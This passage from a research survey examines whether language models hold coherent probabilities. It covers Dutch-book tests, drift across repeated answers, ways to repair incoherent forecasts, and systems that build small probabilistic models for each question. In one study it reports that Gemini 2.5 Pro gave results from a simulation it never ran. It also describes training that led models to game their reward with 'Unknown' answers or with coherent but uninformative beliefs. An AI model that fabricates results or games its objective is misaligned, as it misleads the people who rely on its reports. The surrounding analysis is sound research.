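When a problem was a straightforward calculation with every number given, the models were nearly coherent. The gaps grew when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was only verbal, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. Most of the persistent part of the error varied from problem to problem, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't remove it.

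In one example, DeepSeek's answers about a battery test contradicted each other. A laboratory tested 300 batteries from two production lines. It charged 196 of them slowly, and 132 of those (67%) kept most of their capacity. Potash asked how likely a battery chosen at random from all 300 would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly. The correct answer is 60.5%. The 67% is too high because slow charging worked much better on the older line, and technicians had used it mostly on that line. DeepSeek answered 67%, even though in separate calls it gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for each, which together imply 60.5%.

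### Incoherence as a warning sign

The gap between the two routes can help identify wrong answers. Potash's problems have known correct probabilities, and within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1.

Potash points out that part of this link is simple arithmetic. If two estimates of one probability are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the truth, whoever made them. The warning is just as useful to someone who doesn't know the correct answer, but we can learn less about the models from the correlation.

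A user also can't tell from the gap which estimate to trust. On problems with a gap above 0.5, Gemini's indirect estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. Over all problems, splitting a question into cases gave the better estimate in fewer than half the comparisons for every model.

More reasoning didn't make the models' answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering. They also differ from the others in many other ways, so Potash compared the three wordings of each question within each model. For all seven models, the wording that drew out more reasoning produced answers no more coherent than the other wordings did. This makes sense if each call is separate, because a model can think about one question for a long time without seeing how it answered another.

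### Beliefs that change

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured how much a model's coherence depends on having its other answers in context. They built 30 small scenarios from questions about future events, each of which could reveal a Dutch book. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the related questions came in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios. When they came in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

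A language model computes each answer in a chat from text that includes its earlier answers, so it can make a new probability consistent with those it has already given. Such consistency is evidence that the model can apply the rules of probability, but not that its first answer was a good estimate. If a different question had come first, the model might have given a different coherent set of answers.

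Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models revise their beliefs correctly. In one task, the model had to use the results of up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt supplied every probability needed for Bayes' rule. Five models answered without writing out any reasoning. By the last experiment, each gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did.

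With reasoning switched on, the three newer models that supported it came close to the exact answer. This is compatible with Potash's finding, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Potash compared different amounts of reasoning. Reasoning was not enough in a harder version of the task, where no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed, but reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program.

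Another test needs no evidence and checks for coherence over time, which statisticians call the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had two small models answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single text, with their earlier answers visible each time. A model learns nothing new about the question from its own guesses, so its beliefs are incoherent if it starts with 50% on option A and its expected probability after five guesses is 65%.

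In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, average probabilities did drift over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. But on a set of commonsense questions, the option the model chose most often over a long run was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when Kim and colleagues asked only once. Giving the model a few of its own independent answers at the start removed most of the drift and restored the accuracy.

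### Imitating authors who disagree

Language models first learn by predicting text, and Dragonevskiy argues that this training itself produces incoherence. Suppose a model's training text comes in equal parts from two authors. One always says that a certain bridge is safe, and writes formally 70% of the time. The other always says that the bridge isn't safe, and writes formally 30% of the time.

Of all the formal text, 70% comes from the first author. A model that predicts this text perfectly will therefore say that the bridge is safe with probability 0.7 if the question is formal, and 0.3 if it is casual. In general, if $\rho$ measures how strongly style reveals the author, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, the two credences are

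$$\frac{1+\rho}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.4. A bettor can ask casually and buy a ticket on the bridge being safe for 30 cents, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket for 70 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 40 cents whether or not the bridge is safe, which is an arbitrage profit of 0.2 per unit staked.

Each author is consistent, and so is the model within either style, where it assigns a matching probability of 0.3 or 0.7 to the bridge being unsafe. Its probabilities conflict only between styles. Training on more text or using a larger network can't remove this conflict, because 0.7 and 0.3 are exactly the right predictions about what comes next.

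One objection is that the style of a question is evidence about who is writing, and a rational predictor should use all its evidence. An imitator that gave 0.5 in both cases would be a worse imitator. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that the person who consults a finished model chooses the style freely, and whether they write formally has no bearing on the bridge. Letting the style change the answer is therefore rational for predicting text but irrational for giving advice. The training objective does not train the model to treat the two styles alike, because it never compares answers to the same question in both.

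The reply seems right, but it applies fully only to a model trained only to imitate text. Developers train their models further after that, and rewarding correct answers in every style could weaken the effect. The theorem also doesn't explain inconsistencies within one style, such as the stock prices that failed to add up.

Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small models by asking them the same questions in Russian and in English. Within a single format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024. Between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false ones, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.02 to 0.07 for the others. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on questions about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median profit was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two tickets.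 Dragonevskiy acknowledges that these results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because he noticed the pattern only afterwards.

### Coherent because overconfident

A model can also get a good coherence score by being certain of everything. Dragonevskiy found that the models that had looked most coherent, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gave nearly all their answers close to 0 or 1. The test included claims about invented things, for which 0.5 is often the appropriate answer. So at least part of the apparent improvement with size came from growing overconfidence.

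One model from a different developer, however, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, which suggests that the overconfidence depends on training rather than size.

Other researchers have guarded against systems seeming more coherent just because they are more certain. Potash used only questions whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared two systems on questions where both gave similar probabilities. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, was still more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model.

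### Do the answers reveal beliefs?

Li and colleagues also had to decide what counts as Qwen's credence. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so one can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes", or ask the model to write a number. They used 480 pairs of questions, each asking whether a label applied and whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Qwen's totals missed 1 by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were read from the first word, and by 0.122 when Qwen wrote them out. Jev's missed by 0.064, which was still about five times what its random variation would cause.

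The two methods also erred in different directions. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs when judged by its first word, while its written probabilities for the two tended to add up to slightly more than 1. Some of the measured incoherence may therefore come from how researchers extract the numbers, and the model may have no single credence behind them.

On one philosophical view, a model has such a credence if assuming that it does lets us predict its behavior. To test this, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science studies. They asked 16 questions about each case. In three they asked for a probability, such as the probability that the patient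 was ill, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision that depended on it. They then tried to predict some of the answers from the others, assuming that all 16 reflected a single number, the model's degree of belief.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases with different answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave together. So a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to how it will act. For weak models, the stated probability was a poorer guide, and their behavior was less predictable overall.

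Smolin and Wilder also worded the same choice in different ways. Acting when the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet that wins two points or loses one all call for the same decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet. The strongest model showed little of this difference.

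These results are compatible with the Dutch books. Smolin and Wilder studied one uncertain fact at a time, and a model can act reliably on its credence in each of two claims even when those credences are inconsistent with each other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not a valid probability distribution.

A belief that predicts a model's behavior in one setting can also change in another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of how firmly a model holds a belief. Answers to related questions were a better test. In one of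 the later experiments, accuracy fell by 17.6% on facts when the model also knew related facts well, and by 28.8% on more isolated facts. The researchers see this as a sign that robust beliefs are connected, though the model may just have known more about those topics.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about each case several times, then asked for a probability many times after each start. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning, so the belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the run. On that view, two chats that disagree are more like two people with the same education reaching different conclusions than like one person contradicting themselves. But anyone who combines answers from many chats still has to deal with the disagreement,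 and a bettor can profit from two people who disagree as easily as from one who is inconsistent.

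## Can incoherent beliefs be repaired without losing accuracy?

Someone who collects a language model's credences from separate chats can adjust them afterwards to make them coherent, or have another model reconsider them along with the reasoning behind them. A developer can also train the forecasting model to contradict itself less. Experiments suggest that all three approaches can work, but most of the gain in accuracy comes from information that the credences alone don't contain.

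### Coherent projection

Coherent projection replaces incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones. As in the calculation of arbitrage profit, $p_i$ is the original credence in claim *i*, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if claim *i* is true in world *j* and 0 if not. A program divides a total weight of 1 among the worlds, choosing the weights $w_j$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i \Bigl(p_i - \sum_j M_{ij} w_j\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

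The new credence in each claim is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are the only candidates for mayor, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30. These sum to 1.3. The nearest coherent credences are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, obtained by subtracting 0.1 from each probability. The table shows the scores before and after this change, with any credence above 0.5 counted as a "yes".

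| Winner | Total Brier score | Brier score for "Dana wins" | Correct yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.495 → 0.465 | 0.2025 → 0.3025 | 3 → 2 |
| Eli | 0.695 → 0.665 | 0.3025 → 0.2025 | 1 → 2 |
| Fay | 0.995 → 0.965 | 0.3025 → 0.2025 | 1 → 2 |

The total Brier score improves by 0.03 whoever wins, as expected from the accuracy dominance theorem. But if Dana wins, the score for "Dana wins" gets worse, and fewer yes-or-no answers are correct.

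These results are compatible because the theorem covers only the total over all the adjusted claims. A credence in a single uncertain claim is coherent by itself, so the other half of Predd and colleagues' theorem implies that no change to it is certain to improve its accuracy. Projection therefore gives no guarantee to a user who cares only about Dana's chances.

Scoring credences as yes-or-no answers can hide an improvement or even make it look like a decline. When a model answers "yes" to both a claim and its negation, exactly one answer is right. Projection makes the two answers opposite, so both are right or both are wrong. The same happens when a model answers "yes" to one paraphrase of a claim and "no" to another, and projection makes the answers match. Accuracy rises only if the credence further from 0.5 is usually on the correct side. When Dragonevskiy projected the credences of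 a small model, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases.

The result of projection also depends on how one measures distance. If accuracy is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the matching projection multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor, here about 0.64, and gives 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. The difference matters most for unlikely events. With starting credences of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.05, minimizing squared changes gives 0.525, 0.475 and 0, which rules out a candidate who started with a 5% chance. The logarithmic version never lowers a positive credence to zero unless logic requires it.

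A designer who trusts some credences more than others can give changes to those credences more weight in the repair. If a change to Dana's credence counts ten times as much as a change to the others, the credences become about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.16. The total score still improves, whoever wins, if it uses the same weights. But the designer needs another source for the weights, because they can't tell from the three original numbers which are reliable.

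Projection is fast when there are few possible worlds, but in general it is NP-hard. Projection leaves credences unchanged exactly when they are coherent, so a fast method would also be a fast test of coherence. Programs usually enforce a short list of relations instead, such as "these three credences must sum to 1". The total Brier score still can't get worse, as long as every relation on the list is true.

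### Using the forecaster's reasoning

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the real chances are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right, although the total squared distance from the real chances falls from 0.040 to 0.025. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a repair method should take into account the reasons behind each forecast. One forecast may rest on better evidence, or each may rest on evidence that the other left out.

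Yuan and colleagues took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones. These included its negation, a chain of claims that each imply the next and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question separately, with a short explanation. The researchers then trained a smaller supervisory model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and explanations for a cluster of related questions and revise each probability. The training penalized poor Brier scores, inconsistencies within a cluster and large departures from the original forecasts, with roughly equal weight on each.

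On 1,587 test questions, the Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, but two of them are squared errors, so their percentages overstate the change. The sum of the credences in a claim and its negation typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 before the revision and 0.07 after it.

The supervisory model also removed most of the accuracy gap between questions and their negations. Coherent forecasts of a question and its negation always have equal Brier scores, but GPT-5.1's forecasts scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations. The revised forecasts scored 0.138 and 0.141.

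Yuan and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones and with versions that lacked one ingredient. The table gives the changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are better:

| Method | Brier score | Credences that should sum to 1 | Claims that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
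| Same, without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection alone | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, given the relations but no explanations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection made the answers to the original questions slightly more accurate. The theorem didn't guarantee this, because those questions were only about a seventh of the ones adjusted. The last row shows that a capable model can easily make its answers consistent when it is given the rules. Andrews and Sarkar found much the same when they put all their stock questions in one prompt, but GPT-5.1 became less accurate in the process.

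The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy. The inconsistency penalty contributed almost nothing to it, and ten attempts at the same question were nearly as useful as a cluster of related questions. Neither removing the penalty nor using repeated attempts changed the full method's Brier score significantly. I read this as evidence that coherence and accuracy improved for largely separate reasons. The model became more accurate by weighing more evidence, and more coherent because the training penalized incoherence. Repair still looks promising, because the added coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy.

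The supervisory model leaves some inconsistency because it revises each probability in a separate run. A user could remove the rest by applying projection afterwards, which couldn't make the total Brier score worse.

### Training against a bettor

Revising forecasts takes extra computation for every new batch of questions. A developer can instead do most of the computation in advance by training the forecasting model to be more coherent. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit, which doesn't depend on outcomes, as a penalty in training. The profit changes continuously with the answers, so training can reward small improvements. Andrews also suggests wording each problem in several ways and having a second model look for problems that expose new inconsistencies.

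Dragonevskiy tried a simple version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to answer factual questions while paying a penalty equal to the profit of a bettor who could use two claims at a time. The bettor could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in Russian and in English. Over four runs, the median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. (A profit of 0.237 means that the two credences miss a total of 1 by 0.474.)

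In half the runs, however, the model's beliefs became coherent but uninformative. Sometimes it gave every claim a credence of about 0.5, or became nearly certain of claims that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. The bettor can't profit from either kind of answer, so the penalty is as low for them as for well-informed beliefs. In two of the runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required it to chain comparisons.

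Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score for claims with known answers and gave the bettor's profit less weight. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations averaged 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% after training on facts alone. One run still got clearly worse, and another narrowly missed the target for chained comparisons.

The Brier score accounts for some of the improvement on negations, because it trains the model on the right answer to both a claim and its negation. The median profit was 0.282 after training on facts alone and 0.118 with the Brier score but no bettor. But the Brier score didn't reduce conflicts between Russian and English. Adding the bettor cut the average profit from those conflicts from 0.137 to 0.041. These results support Dragonevskiy's argument that ordinary training leaves such conflicts in place.

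Results were mixed for a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between languages fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But accuracy on facts dropped to 51% in one of the four runs. This drop did not occur in four further runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger Brier term, so the right balance may depend on the model's size. Four runs are too few to show how reliable the fix is.

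### Training for accuracy or stability

Training a model to forecast accurately can make it more coherent even if nothing in the training compares its answers with one another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from a forecasting site. Most of the questions asked for a name or place and the probability that the answer was right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks.

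Coherence violations, as measured by a bettor's profit, fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% for conjunctions and by 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for claims and their negations. Training for accuracy can therefore improve coherence overall without improving it for every relation between claims.

The reward can also encourage uninformative answers. Chandak and colleagues first scored an answer given with probability *q* as $1-(1-q)^2$ if it was right and $-q^2$ if it was wrong. A model that reports 10% for an answer with a 10% chance of being right can expect a reward of only 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability near zero earns about zero, and the model trained with this reward did so about 40% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer raised the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The bonus doesn't encourage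 the model to overstate its confidence, because it doesn't depend on the stated probability.

Kim and colleagues found that a model's predictions drift when it answers the same question repeatedly. To remove this drift, they used a "self-consistency loss", which trains the model's early predictions to match its expected later ones.

The untrained Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate after a long run of answers than after one, so its later predictions aren't an obviously good target for training. But the training greatly reduced the drift, and the trained model kept its accuracy when it saw one of its own independent answers first. It got 78% of commonsense questions right, the same as the untrained model answering once. With five such answers, its Brier scores were better than the untrained model's on all three sets of questions.

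The loss compares the model's answers only with each other, so it can make a false belief more stable. It applies to repeated answers to the same question and does not directly penalize inconsistency between a claim and its negation.

### Relations that nobody listed

Projection and the bettor's penalty enforce only the relations that someone has listed or a model has found. Training can carry over to other relations, but not reliably. Dragonevskiy trained a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested it on a Russian phrase for negation that it hadn't seen in training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a version trained without the bettor. In the first experiment with Qwen, however, the average profit on conjunctions, which the bettor had never used, barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after.

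A model can learn to pick out real relations itself. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed bettor with a small neural network that divided its stakes among eight possible bets, four based on real relations and four on false ones. Without being told which were which, the network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real ones, up from about half. But choosing among eight prepared bets is much easier than finding logical relations in ordinary text.

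A false relation on the list can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose Gus joins the race for mayor, and the model gives Dana, Eli and Fay probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for Gus. A program that still requires the first three probabilities to sum to 1 adds a fifteenth to each. If Gus wins, the total Brier score for those three rises from 0.22 to 0.34. The theorem doesn't prevent this because the program has left out the possible world in which Gus wins.

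Yuan and colleagues had a model check the relations in their clusters of questions. It rejected only one of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 sets of alternatives, since it is harder to list every possible outcome than to negate a claim. They reviewed 150 of the approved relations by hand and found no errors. Their method misses conflicts between clusters, because each question belongs to only one cluster. They say cost and running time keep them from making large numbers of forecasts consistent with each other.

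Another problem is that a new question can change credences that have already been repaired. Suppose projection has repaired the three-candidate forecast, leaving Dana with 0.45. A user now asks whether Eli or Fay will win, and the model outputs 0.65, although its repaired credences imply 0.55. Projecting all four credences gives 0.41 for Dana, 0.37 for Eli, 0.22 for Fay and 0.59 for the new claim. The credence for Dana has fallen by four points because someone asked another question, and anyone who acted on the 0.45 relied on a number that has since been revised.

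The system could keep its earlier answers and give 0.55 for the new claim, but then its beliefs would depend on the order of the questions. If the user had asked about Eli or Fay first, the system would have kept the 0.65 and given Dana 0.35.

Repair therefore shifts the computation needed for coherence to a later step, and the trade-off remains. For a short, fixed list of important claims, this computation is modest, and repair can also make the forecasts more accurate. But when a system must answer any question, each new claim can conflict with all the earlier ones, and restoring coherence is the same hard problem as before.

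## Can a system build a small coherent model for each question?

A system can avoid most of the work of repair if it doesn't try to keep all its answers coherent with each other. For each question, it can choose the few variables that matter most, build a joint distribution over them and calculate the answer. Exact calculation is fast because a model with few variables can't have a high treewidth. All the answers from one model are coherent with each other, but models for different questions may assign different probabilities to the same claim.

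### Small worlds and fragments

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived rules of rational choice from a few axioms. Strictly, the axioms apply to a single decision about how to live one's whole life, given every way the world might turn out. Savage thought nobody could make that decision, and that people instead reason about "small worlds" that leave out most distinctions. In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook's small world has two states, a good egg and a rotten one. Each state covers countless complete possible worlds that differ in other ways, such as tomorrow's weather.

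Leaving out distinctions doesn't cause incoherence if each state gets the total probability of the worlds it covers. But Savage saw that a person's choices in a small world could obey every axiom and still imply different probabilities from those the person would reach by considering the whole world. He thought such a small world was unlikely to mislead people, but he had no practical test for identifying one.

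The philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea to explain beliefs that clash. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three together are not. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis didn't believe everything. His explanation is that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent and so none containing all three, and that different situations called up different fragments.

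Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo extend this to things that people know but can't always retrieve. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" does. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with a table that lists the information available to them for each kind of task.

Daniel Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions. On his account, someone who believes an answer to one question should also believe what that answer implies about any smaller question contained in the first, so a person who knows the whole bus timetable knows when the first bus leaves. But the person may fail to combine the timetable with the answer to a separate question, such as how long it takes to walk to the bus stop.

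All these accounts leave open how a reasoner finds the right small world or fragment for a new question. This is the main practical problem in building a machine this way.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat and colleagues began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten statements on 100,000 concepts. The team first tried to keep the whole collection consistent but gave up.

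Instead, they put every statement in a context, which they called a microtheory. One context might contain "there are no vampires", and another, for Bram Stoker's novel, "Dracula is a vampire". A context can inherit statements from more general contexts, so the one for the novel can inherit facts about trains and London without inheriting "there are no vampires". A user asks each question within a context, and the program uses only the statements that context contains or inherits.

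This also made the statements shorter. Lenat's example is the rule that people should carry an umbrella if it is raining. The rule assumes that the person is outdoors, is not already soaked, and so on. The context can state such assumptions once for all its rules.

In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Lenat compared the contexts to tectonic plates. Neighboring contexts disagree only slightly, but contexts twenty steps apart may flatly contradict each other. This did little harm, because the program rarely needed to use distant contexts together.

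Cyc's contexts are logically consistent, which is a weaker property than having coherent credences. Early versions attached numbers to statements to show how certain they were. The team dropped these numbers, partly because the program treated the difference between one person's 97 and another's 98 as meaningful. Later versions weigh arguments for and against a conclusion instead. People had to write the contexts by hand, so Cyc had none for a question that nobody had prepared for.

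### Separate markets for related bets

The same choice arises with real prices in prediction markets. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a racetrack, where each kind of bet has its own small market with its own prices. A bet on a horse to win therefore doesn't directly change the odds that it will finish in the top two, although logically it should.

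A combinatorial market prices related bets together. It usually relies on a market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at some price. A popular one, which the economist Robin Hanson designed, gives every complete outcome $\omega$ a weight of $e^{q_\omega/b}$. Here $q_\omega$ is the number of shares sold that pay out in $\omega$, and $b$ controls how fast prices move. The price of a bet *S* is its share of the total weight:

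$$p_S = \frac{\sum_{\omega \in S} e^{q_\omega/b}}{\sum_{\tau} e^{q_\tau/b}}.$$

All the prices come from one distribution, so they are coherent. But a race with 20 horses has about 2.4 × 10^18 finishing orders, and the formula sums a weight for every order.

Chen and colleagues proved that calculating these prices is #P-hard, even if traders can bet only that a certain horse will finish in a certain position. They start from a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each of *n* horses and a column for each position. A finishing order is "allowed" if the grid has a 1 for every horse in the position where it finishes. Counting the allowed orders is known to be #P-hard.

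Now let *N* = *n*! + 1, and suppose traders have bought *b* ln(*N* + 1) shares in each cell that contains a 1 and *b* ln *N* shares in each cell that contains a 0. The weight of an order is then a product of *n* factors, each equal to *N* + 1 or *N*. When divided by *N*, this weight leaves a remainder of 1 if the order is allowed and 0 if not, so the total weight leaves a remainder equal to the number of allowed orders. We can calculate the total weight from prices in a series of such markets, each with one horse fewer than the last, so a fast way to calculate prices would also give a fast way to count the allowed orders.

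The particular coherent prices that Hanson's formula requires are hard to calculate, but it is not hard to find some coherent prices for these bets. As with the table for matching workers to jobs, it is enough that every row and column sums to one. Chen and colleagues offer a faster pricing method that still limits the market maker's losses. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of formulas.

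One solution is to restrict the bets. In a knockout tournament, a market maker can use a Bayesian network to compute prices in polynomial time for bets on how far each team will get. But then it can't offer a bet that one team will win more games than another.

Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a compromise in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (2012). Their program keeps small markets that are each coherent and removes some of the inconsistencies between them. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with two markets, one on how many games Duke will win in a basketball tournament and one on how many Cornell will win. If both teams win their first four games, they meet in the fifth round, so at most one of them can win five or more.

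Suppose a ticket on five or more wins costs 60 cents for Duke and 50 cents for Cornell. A trader who sells one of each collects about $1.10 and pays out at most $1. The program looks for prices that violate a constraint in this way and makes the profitable trade itself, which lowers the prices until they sum to no more than $1. News that helps Duke can then lower Cornell's price, although the markets are separate. This also means traders earn money for what they know about basketball rather than for spotting inconsistent prices quickly.

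The program removes only the clashes that its constraints cover. For some sets of bets, the constraints can cover every clash. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021), for example, describes a market in which people bet on the range a number will fall in, and a suitable set of constraints removes all arbitrage. But in general, someone has to work out good constraints for each new type of bet.

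Kroer and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining clashes. Their program periodically applies coherent projection to the prices, using software that solves many hard logical problems quickly in practice. They tested it on 88,000 trades in about 5,000 kinds of ticket on the 2010 college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes. Once the calculation became fast enough to use, the program's prices were more accurate than those of the constraint method.

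### Language models that write small models

Cyc's engineers and the market designers had to decide in advance what each small model would cover, but a language model can set that scope when a question arrives. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this and tests whether people reason in a similar way.

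Their system reads a short story about a sports tournament, such as a series of canoe races, and answers questions about the athletes. It works in five steps:

1. The language model translates each result and question into code, using placeholder names for anything not yet defined.
2. It describes in plain words the hidden variables that matter, such as strength and effort, and how they vary.
3. It lists which variables depend on which.
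4. It turns all this into a probabilistic program, which is code that generates imaginary tournaments at random.
5. The computer runs the program many times, discards the tournaments that contradict the story, and counts how often each answer occurs in the rest.

In the early steps, the language model writes several drafts, scores them and keeps the best. If Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in the story's first match, the program can include a line that cuts Kay's pulling strength by 30% from then on. A tug-of-war model written in advance would have no variable for the injury.

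Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. The first two had 78 and 80 participants, and in the third, 20 people judged stories to which other people had added unexpected details. The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as the average answers of one half of the participants matched those of the other half. The same language model matched people less well when it answered without writing a program, especially in the third experiment. Without a program, it tended to overreact to surprises, sometimes rating a strong athlete as weak after a single loss. Because the stories have no correct answers, the experiments measured resemblance to people rather than accuracy.

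Other systems use simpler models to make decisions and forecasts. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, estimate which of two outcomes is more likely from a list of relevant factors. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, use many more factors and allow for dependence between them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, start with evidence that a search program has already collected. In each system, a language model supplies the ingredients and a separate program combines them:

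| System | Variables | Dependencies | Numbers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' | Whatever the story seems to need | Any that code can express | Written into the program | Sampling |
| BIRD | A short list of factors for a general situation | Each factor bears on the outcome separately | Fitted to rough verbal judgments | Exact |
| ANCHOR | Many factors, grouped by theme | Hidden variables link related factors | Supplied by the language model | Exact, averaged over two networks |
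| LEAP | The outcome and each piece of evidence | Evidence from different sources is independent, given the outcome | A starting probability, and a strength for each piece of evidence | Exact |

BIRD might have to decide whether a city should build a charging station at a certain location. The language model lists factors such as traffic and access. The program then picks 128 random combinations of them and asks the language model how likely the station would be a good choice in each, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It converts the words into numbers and finds a probability $p_j$ for each factor so that the formula

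$$\frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

comes close to all the answers. If heavy traffic alone gives 0.7 and easy access alone gives 0.6, the two together give 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78.

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on pairs of circumstances that favored the same outcome. BIRD gave each circumstance a probability separately, and the researchers checked whether the probabilities agreed with people about which circumstance gave stronger support, or whether the two were equal. BIRD got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.59. GPT-4 got 0.29 when it stated the probabilities itself, slightly worse than the 0.33 expected from guessing, but 0.54 when it saw both circumstances at once and only had to choose. Its main weakness was therefore that its separate answers weren't comparable, which a shared model fixes. The exact numbers mattered less, since BIRD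 still got 0.57 when every factor was given 75%, 50% or 25%, according to which outcome it favored.

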